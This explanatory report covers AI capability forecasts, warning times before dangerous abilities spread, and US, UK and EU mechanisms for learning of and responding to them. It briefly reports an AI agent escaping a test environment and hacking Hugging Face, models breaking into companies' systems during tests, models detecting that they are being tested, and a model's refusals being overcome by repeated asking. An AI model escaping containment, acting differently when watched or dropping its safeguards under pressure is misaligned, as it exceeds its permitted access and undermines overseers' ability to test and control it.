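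### A biological forecast overtaken by events

AI may gain a dangerous capability long before it can run a laboratory. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people, and how AI would change that likelihood.

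| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the risk per year |
|---|---|
| No new AI capability | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| The same capability, with mandatory synthesis screening and stronger safeguards on AI models | 0.4% |

If these risks stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 per cent without the new capability, 14 per cent with it, and 4 per cent with both the capability and the safeguards. No one has a record of similar events to check such small probabilities against, so the estimates are better evidence of what experts worry about than of the true risk. The experts' judgement that safeguards would remove most of the added danger is also untested.

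Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. A comparison with teams of virologists found that OpenAI's o3 had reached the level of the best team in April 2025, before the institute published the study that July. Most of the experts were therefore wrong by at least five years about a capability in their own field.

That doesn't mean the annual risk has risen to 1.5 per cent, because the experts gave that figure when a model with such a score was still hypothetical. They may have assumed that it would also help a great deal in practice. The Active Site trial later found no significant benefit for novices in the laboratory, although the models it used did well on written tests. Experts who saw both results might now give a lower figure, or a higher one if they also considered the models of late 2026.

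## What do short forecasts change for policymakers?

Short forecasts mainly change when policymakers have to start work. If a safeguard takes three years to build, and anyone can download a capability six months after it first appears, work on the safeguard has to start well before the capability appears, when there is less evidence that it will be needed. Policymakers and researchers disagree about how much to do on thin evidence. Measures that would be useful even if the forecasts are wrong are fairly easy to defend, much easier than restrictions on AI development, which some critics think would do more harm than good.

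### When a safeguard comes too late

A safeguard comes too late when its preparation time is longer than the warning time. Suppose the detergent company's factory runs on old control software that would take 18 months to replace. In January, researchers find that a new AI model can break into such software. Five months later, a model with the same ability is free to download. If the company starts replacing its software in January, it will be vulnerable for 13 months:

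months of exposure = preparation time − warning time − head start

The head start is the time from the start of the work to the first sign of danger, which is zero in this case. The company could have closed the gap by starting 13 months sooner or by finishing the work in five months. AI developers and governments could have helped by slowing the spread of the capability.

This problem remains under a late forecast. If the dangerous model appears in 2040 instead of 2027, the company has longer to get a head start, but the warning time may still be only five months. So people who expect slow progress still need to ask whether waiting for the first sign would leave enough time.

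Preparation times vary widely. Software companies can often fix an error within weeks, but replacing a weakened cipher might take most of a decade if no alternative has been designed. Political delay adds to these times. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations for AI-driven cyberattacks, just as the Five Eyes governments warned that a dramatic increase in such attacks was months away.

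### How far AI can move while legislators write a law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and the law entered into force about 39 months later, in August 2024. Many of its obligations began after that. ChatGPT came out during this process, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal did not include.

Small differences in doubling time greatly change how much a capability grows over 39 months. If it doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(39/d) in that period. A doubling time of five months gives about 220-fold growth, while seven months, METR's original estimate, gives about 47-fold. AISI's eight-month estimate for cyber tasks would give 29-fold growth. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 3.9 months for open-weight models, which would give about 1,000-fold growth.

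These figures measure growth in the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time. If models can complete one-hour tasks when legislators start work on a law, 220-fold growth would let later models complete tasks of five and a half working weeks by the time the law takes effect. With 47-fold growth, they could complete tasks of a little over one week. Nobody knows whether a trend will last for 39 months, and the measurements also depend on how much text testers let a model process. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex could complete cyber tasks of about 3.1 hours. When the researchers let it process five times as much text, the figure rose to 10.5 hours.

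As with AISI's cyber trend, AI systems that can complete longer tasks won't necessarily cause proportionally more harm, and harm may not rise smoothly. If no available model can do one step of an attack, a hundredfold improvement at the other steps may cause no harm, and a small improvement at that step may then cause a lot. The AI Act example shows only that AI systems may change greatly between when legislators begin a law and when they finish it.

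Some governments can act much faster than the EU did, for example by executive order. But an order doesn't give an agency the staff or equipment to carry it out.

### How much warning open-weight models leave

Developers of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. Releasing a model's weights gives up most of that control, so a capability becomes widely available no later than when a good open-weight model has it. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough upper limit on warning time, counting from the closed model's release.

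Several groups measured this lag in 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the score of each major open-weight release. AISI ran hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested two Chinese models, first DeepSeek V4 Pro and later GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Epoch AI compared models on its general capabilities index, and Barry used Epoch's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

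| Source | Ability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| Raschka | General, best US open-weight model | December 2026 | 175 days at release, 177 days by December 3 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in 2025 |
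| CAISI | General, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |

The lag at release is the more useful of Raschka's figures for estimating warning time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The gap grew to 93 days by December 3 only because 29 more days had passed. Anyone who waited for Fable 5.1 before starting on a safeguard would have had about two months before the weights were published.

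Estimates of how far open-weight models lag differ partly because they use different tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as good as models released two months earlier on tests that DeepSeek had chosen, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows a similar pattern, with a lag of 8–10 months on private tests and 4–6 months on public ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, and can choose to report the tests that suit them. Short estimates from public tests may therefore exaggerate how close open-weight models are. But planners who overestimate the lag will be in more trouble than those who underestimate it.

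Warning time can also be shorter than the lag, because someone may get around a closed model's safeguards or steal its weights before any open-weight model catches up. Warning time can be longer if a developer tells the authorities about a model before releasing it, as Anthropic did with selected defenders and Mythos Preview. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score with private models well before the public sees it. If they don't tell anyone, outsiders can't use that time.

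Running an open-weight model also costs money, but the cost is a weak obstacle in cybersecurity. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again a few times.

None of the estimates measures help with biological weapons, which is a large gap. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. It also can't say whether open-weight models will match April's unusually large jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly as they matched earlier progress.

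### Using the delay

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and have a chance to put defences in place. Toner argues against those who would try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all, by tracking chips, locking up model weights and building safeguards into every model.

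Toner's argument relies on two cost trends. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any particular level of ability gets cheaper. Governments can therefore monitor the frontier by concentrating on a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But keeping a fixed ability away from terrorists requires watching more people each year, because an ability that once needed a world-class cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, so inspectors had to monitor more and more people. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

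Toner thinks the danger remains if people stop there and conclude that nobody should try, as many supporters of open-weight models do. She wants governments to use the buffer for large defensive projects. She also wants companies to lengthen it by delaying open releases of the most capable models by months or years, and researchers to lengthen it by getting better at forecasting specific dangerous abilities, so that defensive work starts sooner. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made the related argument that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

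Toner acknowledges that this could fail. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, or several threats might arrive at once. The buffer of two to ten months given above is long enough to repair a lot of software, but would also be too short to rebuild a power company's computer systems. For slow projects, better forecasting probably matters more than delaying an open release. A six-month delay gives a two-year project six more months, while a forecast could give it the whole two years.

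### The evidence dilemma

To get a head start, policymakers have to act before the evidence is good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Rules adopted too early may be useless or even harmful and can become entrenched, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave policymakers without protection when they need it.

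The Active Site trial illustrates both problems. A government that assumed in 2025 that chatbots would let most novices do advanced laboratory work would have been wrong about the models of the time. One that waited for the trial's results would have received them in 2026, when newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back. Bengio and colleagues add that pre-release tests have become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested.

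Anthropic's position has changed as evidence has arrived. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how to test for them. Detailed laws would probably have missed the real dangers and created pointless paperwork. Anthropic therefore supported laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, so that legislators could write better-targeted rules later.

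Amodei believes that Mythos Preview ended that period. He now wants mandatory outside testing of the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government would be able to block a model's release, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft. He opposes going straight to the measures that even more dangerous systems might require, but wants to lay the foundations for adopting them quickly.

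This is a reasonable way to handle the dilemma, but it has taken time. Amodei himself worries that the government's early steps are at least a year behind the technology, and he notes that Congress can take several years to act. A testing law might arrive several model generations after the model that prompted it. Anthropic also isn't a neutral adviser, since it already runs such tests and would pass them more easily than a new competitor.

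### Decide now, act later

In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to take a specific measure if AI reaches a specific capability or level of risk. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that a determined user couldn't get that help and that terrorists couldn't steal the model. A developer that couldn't do both would not release the model or even store it.

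People don't have to agree on a forecast to support the promise. Someone who expects the capability next year will expect the promise to produce strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks the capability will never arrive can accept the promise because it will require little beyond the testing. The promise also gives the company's security team a target.

It is hard to test whether a model has reached the threshold. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make a real weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks. A model that fails them is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky suggests acting when a model appears to be near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. AI companies did something similar in 2025 when they added precautionary safeguards.

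If-then commitments work best for measures that can be taken quickly, such as switching on a filter or delaying a release. If a measure takes three years and the warning time is six months, starting when the capability appears means finishing two and a half years late. Commitments also bind only those who make them. A company can hold a model back until its safeguards are ready, but a rival that has made no commitment can still publish the weights of a similar model.

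### Act now, if it is cheap

Slow measures have to start without waiting for a trigger. Suppose replacing the factory's control software two years early would cost the detergent company an extra $1 million, and a successful attack would cost it $50 million. Early replacement is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a successful attack by more than two percentage points. Short forecasts strengthen the case for early replacement because they imply that an attack in those two years is more likely.

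If the new software would also save $1 million in repairs, the company should replace the old software whatever the forecast. Replacing it is then a low-regret measure, meaning it is worth its cost even if the feared capability never arrives. Such measures avoid much of the evidence dilemma because a wrong forecast about AI would do little harm. But there may not be enough of them, since some dangers might require an expensive measure that is useless if the forecast is wrong.

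*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, makes a broader case for starting early. They argue that AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that governments would face important decisions in quick succession, many of them hard to reverse. If progress were ten times as fast as usual, a 39-month legislative process would span more than 32 years' worth of it. They also argue that some preparation has to happen now because people can't always leave these problems to future AI systems, even if better AI might help governments decide. Their argument is strongest for preparations with long lead times and weaker for detailed rules about technologies that nobody has yet invented, where the risk of getting the rules wrong is greatest.

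### Stop early: the case of mirror bacteria

In a few cases, scientists have agreed to hold back from a line of research long before the danger was close. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, and all known organisms use the same forms. A mirror bacterium would be an artificial organism made from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to support attempts to, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe.

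The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. Nobody had made one, so they based their argument on what biologists know about immunity and ecology, not on an accident or experiment. Some of them had worked towards mirror cells and changed their minds.

This is a useful precedent for acting on theoretical evidence when the harm could be irreversible, but it was an unusually easy case. Few laboratories were doing the work, no company was making money from it, and researchers could keep studying individual mirror molecules, which might make good medicines. AI development has hundreds of billions of dollars invested in it, and the research that makes a model better at designing enzymes may also make it better at designing something harmful. The precedent applies more directly to narrow lines of research that AI might make feasible than to AI development itself.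 Restraint is easiest before anyone has built a career or a business on the work, and AI could make that happen sooner.

### The 23 recommendations of the Institute for Progress

The most detailed attempt to choose measures under short forecasts is *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It examines the argument of more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who asked the US government in July to prepare for slowing down automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues found some empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but much weaker evidence about how far it would accelerate AI or how dangerous that would be. They concluded that some preparation was justified anyway, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand something badly designed,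 such as a ban on new data centres.

They propose that any measure adopted now should meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
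- It does not create a regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse.

Their 23 recommendations fall into seven areas. The last column gives an assessment of how well each area meets their criteria.

| Area | Number | Main measures | Fit with the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Companies share data on automation; Congress requires disclosure and incident reports | Good, though voluntary sharing may cost the most open companies something |
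| Government capacity | 3 | At least $84 million a year for CAISI; clearer agency roles; more intelligence work | Good for CAISI, less clear for intelligence |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI drafts guidelines, including if-then commitments | Good, because drafting is cheap |
| Verification | 6 | Tools for checking how others use AI chips | Fair, because much of the value depends on a future agreement |
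| Resilience | 2 | Better cybersecurity and biosecurity | Very good |
| The US lead in AI | 7 | Chip controls, protection of models, electricity and data centres | Mixed |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China and with other countries' AI institutes | Good |

Resilience is the easiest to justify, since hospitals need protection from ordinary criminals and flu whatever happens to AI. CAISI's $84 million budget is also easy to justify. It would pay for about 184 staff, and the government would need people who understand frontier models even if progress slowed.

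The seven recommendations for extending the US lead fit the criteria least well. Export controls on chips affect nearly every use of AI in the countries they target, including harmless ones, so they don't meet the first two criteria in those countries. They may help with the fourth, because a cautious American company could slow down more comfortably with a bigger lead. They might also lengthen warning time. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model is Chinese and was 64 days behind at release, while the best American one was 175 days behind. New power stations would be useful in any case. New data centres would help spread AI's benefits, but companies could also use the same ones to automate AI research faster.

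The intelligence proposals raise a problem with the fifth criterion. Fist and colleagues want analysts of Chinese technology to have wide access to raw intelligence on their targets. That might give earlier warning, but a secret programme is harder for outsiders to check than a published guideline. The proposals strengthen existing agencies rather than create a new regulatory body, but the danger of misuse is similar.

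Events since August suggest that the guidelines may be the most urgent item. As an example of a threshold for action, Fist and colleagues described a hypothetical AI system that develops an efficient attack on a widely used encryption method. Four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their own cryptographic discoveries. Outsiders can't tell whether those would have crossed such a threshold, but the question became a practical one in less time than agencies often take to consult on a draft.

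### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think much of this planning rests on a mistaken view of how quickly AI takes effect. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. Methods may improve in months, but products take longer because developers must make them reliable in real conditions, and adoption takes longer still because people have to change how they work. Factory owners saw little benefit from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious, as in medicine. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over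 decades".

On this view, the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete is a poor predictor of how fast the world will change, and policymakers will usually have time to observe problems and correct them. The Active Site trial gives this view some support, because models that did well on written tests did not significantly help novices with the central laboratory tasks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to building policy on speculative risks. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe with much confidence, whereas the harms of drastic measures are fairly certain. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands would reduce competition, concentrate power and leave fewer people able to study the models or build defences. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, drastic measures meant for superintelligence would make things much worse. They would prioritise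 reducing uncertainty and rely on resilience against catastrophic risks.

A follow-up from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, describes attempts to stop AI from spreading as brittle, because they depend on a single chokepoint. Resilience spreads defences across society, so one failure does less damage. The follow-up argues that governments neglect resilience because it requires them to get better at ordinary policymaking, and a dramatic intervention against a handful of AI companies is easier to justify. Governments that keep neglecting it may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later.

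The AI Futures Project disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that policymakers can give speculative risks a low priority, and that they shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't yet immediate. The argument from slow adoption is weaker when the concern is misuse. A criminal gang doesn't have to train staff, satisfy regulators or worry about lawsuits before it relies on a new AI system, as a hospital does, and a few early adopters could do great damage while most of the economy was still running pilot projects.

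Slow adoption also works against defenders. Hospitals, water companies and government departments need to install safeguards, and if they take decades to absorb new technology, they will need a long time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that AI will transform the economy slowly, but slow adoption makes it more valuable to start preparing early, at least in software and cryptography. In biology, the practical obstacles they describe hold back attackers as well, so their case for patience is stronger there.

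Sorting risks into real and speculative ones is also harder when they change category so fast. An AI discovery that affected encryption in everyday use would have seemed speculative in mid-2025, but governments were responding to one by December 2026.

In practice, the two sides agree on much. Narayanan and Kapoor, Toner, and the Institute for Progress all favor better evidence and greater resilience. The two sides disagree mainly about restricting AI itself, where Narayanan and Kapoor's warnings about concentrated power deserve weight. Their objection to acting on speculative risk is less persuasive as a general rule. The danger from mirror bacteria was entirely speculative, but scientists still had good reason to hold back because so few people would lose anything if the fear proved mistaken.

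## How would a government learn of a dangerous capability in time?

In most cases, a government would learn of a dangerous capability only if the company that made the model chose to report it. No US federal law requires developers to report that a model has gained a dangerous capability, and the main federal testing scheme is voluntary. California and the European Union require some disclosures, mostly about models that a company is releasing or harm that has already happened. Bills in Congress would go further, but none has become law.

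Suppose an AI company discovers that a model it hasn't released can break into the kind of old control software that runs the detergent company's factory. The factory's owner and the software's maker both need to know. For the warning to reach them, the tester has to tell the AI company's managers, the managers have to tell an agency that understands the result, and the agency has to warn factories without giving attackers the idea.

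### Who finds out first

The developer's own staff usually learn of a dangerous capability first, because they have the model before anyone else. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then said that its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The public learned of both incidents because the developers disclosed them.

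Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, point out that a developer may keep quiet about a dangerous capability for fear of leaking trade secrets or attracting regulators. An independent researcher who finds the same capability may instead publish the details before anyone has prepared a defence.

### Testing before release

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to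 other "trusted partners", who get early access partly to strengthen critical infrastructure. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, so the access period might never begin if a company kept a model for its own use, as developers increasingly do with their strongest models.

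Thirty days is enough to repair some software errors, but the factory in this example needs 18 months to replace its control software. The order's other provisions do more for the factory. They direct the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, which would find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. They also direct the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

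Britain's AISI tests frontier models before release, as it did with Mythos Preview. It too depends on developers' cooperation, because no British law gives it a right to see an unreleased model.

### A secret threshold

The White House finished the voluntary framework on August 3 but did not publish it. The order classifies the threshold, which officials share with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders had expected to see the framework because the order does not classify the framework itself. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

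Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described some of the framework's contents, citing sources who had attended briefings. The framework covers only closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* noted that the White House had not confirmed whether any company had agreed to submit a model. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

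There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and adversaries could learn which abilities worry the US. There seems to be much less reason to keep the rules for choosing trusted partners secret. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for NIST to publish those rules. It also objected that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It suggested bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would take some time, but it would deal with the most serious objection without publishing anything sensitive.

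### CAISI's budget

CAISI is the government's main centre for understanding frontier AI, but the order doesn't mention it. CAISI is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency, and the order gives Commerce only a consulting role. NIST has separately announced a multi-agency task force to evaluate models before release, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes.

CAISI has about $15 million a year. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, in a request that it prepared before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. The $84 million proposal comes from the Institute for Progress, or IFP, which costed every job that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gives CAISI:

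| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Running tests and tracking progress, including abroad | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Computing, contractors, management and other overheads | About $32 million |

A limited version would cost $26 million, almost exactly what the White House requested. It could run basic tests of whether AI models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, but it would have little capacity to help set up a proposed network for banks and utilities to warn one another of AI-enabled attacks. That network might matter more to the factory than another round of tests. According to ArcaMax, a draft bill in June would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, more than IFP wanted.

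The $84 million figure is a rough estimate based on interviews and staffing at similar organisations, and it assumes the same salary for everyone. But CAISI's present budget is clearly small for the work. If the US spent the same share of its government budget on this as the UK does, CAISI would have $850 million. IFP also reports that CISA, which is responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. Money alone would not have fixed that, and even if CAISI hires excellent testers, it may still have no right to see a model.

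### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework. All covered developers, regardless of revenue, must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. That term mostly covers harm that has already occurred. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the July break-ins probably would not have qualified on that ground.

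SB 53 does cover models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company considered the discovery about factory software such a risk, the news might reach the state up to three months later. An official there would then have to recognise its importance and pass it on.

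New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments have made it similar to California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers have also passed a transparency bill for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time they put a model on the market, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers since August 2026. Those duties apply to models on the EU market, so they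 generally would not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research in California.

### What the bills would add

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would deal most directly with the Monday discovery. It covers capabilities as well as incidents. A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about an ability that could seriously help with cyberattacks on important systems or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It would also have to report a model that, unprompted, showed it could greatly speed up AI research, if this could have serious implications for security. These requirements would apply whether or not the model had been released, so Commerce would hear about the factory software by the following Monday.

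To encourage candour, the bill would keep the reports out of public records and bar governments from using them to regulate or penalise the developer, though agencies could still act on them to prevent harm. This is a sensible trade-off for an early-warning system. But the seven days begin only when a developer knows or reasonably believes that the model has the ability, and the bill doesn't require developers to check for it, so a company that tested less would have less to report.

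The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require more checking. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, including a loss of control in which nobody was hurt. Large developers would also submit summaries of the risks from internal use about every three months. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days if a new ability invalidated its earlier conclusions. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict even internal use of the model.

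Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation considers this the most promising bill so far, partly because it leaves technical standards to the verifiers, who can update them. But it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing, some of those models could fall below the threshold and escape the bill's requirements.

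The bill would also take effect slowly. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if Congress passed the bill now, the first verifier might not start work until mid-2028.

The sponsors want a single national standard to replace differing state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Critics of an earlier draft argued that states should continue to lead. California's law is working now, so replacing it before the federal one is running would leave a gap.

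Moran's bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026), and the FRONTIER Act was pending there in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Any bill still unfinished when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A government could also learn of a dangerous capability from a developer's employees. SB 53 already protects staff who assess the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers across the country. *US Federal* (Samp, Tobey et al., 2026) reports that the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed also included protections. These protections are useful because the government then doesn't have to rely on managers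 to report a danger, but an employee still has to risk their career and know whom to contact.

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | What officials would learn | Covers models used only internally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | In force, voluntary | How well a model can hack | Only if the developer asks |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Incidents in 15 days; risk summaries every three months | Yes |
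| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, starts January 2027 | Incidents in 72 hours; risk summaries | Yes |
| EU AI Act and code | Act binding, code voluntary | Safety report by release; serious incidents in 2–15 days | Generally no |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | Dangerous abilities and incidents in 7 days | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Incidents in 72 hours; risk summaries; verifiers' reports | Yes |
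| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Whatever employees report | Yes |

### Finder, coordinator, defender

A report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) designed a system for this, based on how security researchers privately warn a software company before publishing a flaw. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside tester, reports a dangerous capability to a "coordinator" in government, who sorts the reports and sends the important ones to "defenders", who could be agencies, AI companies or infrastructure operators. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, find out.

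In the shorter version by Kraprayoon and colleagues, the coordinator would be an office in the Commerce Department with 15 staff and $8 million a year, handling between 100 and 1,000 reports. Separate groups would prepare responses to each kind of threat. The Energy Department, for example, would lead on nuclear weapons. Kraprayoon and colleagues argue for reporting capabilities because a report of an incident comes too late to prevent it. Most laws passed since then still concentrate on incidents.

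The plan built on a 2023 executive order that made developers share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and nobody has created the coordinating office. The Treasury's clearinghouse partly fills that role for software flaws, but a biologist who discovered that a free design tool had become dangerously good would have no obvious equivalent to report to. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, from House Science Committee Republicans, would give such people a voluntary reporting programme at NIST.

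The handling of the year's cryptography discoveries resembled the 2024 plan in some ways. The companies, as finders, told the government privately, and agencies warned defenders without publishing the method. But no public rule told the companies what to report or to whom. The NSA also came close to being both coordinator and defender. An office with no code-breaking mission would be better placed to decide which independent cryptographers should see a finding. The case was easier than many future ones would be because replacement encryption already existed. If a model made a pathogen easier to produce, a software update could not fix the problem.

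### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October, outsiders have been able to examine two developers much more closely. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

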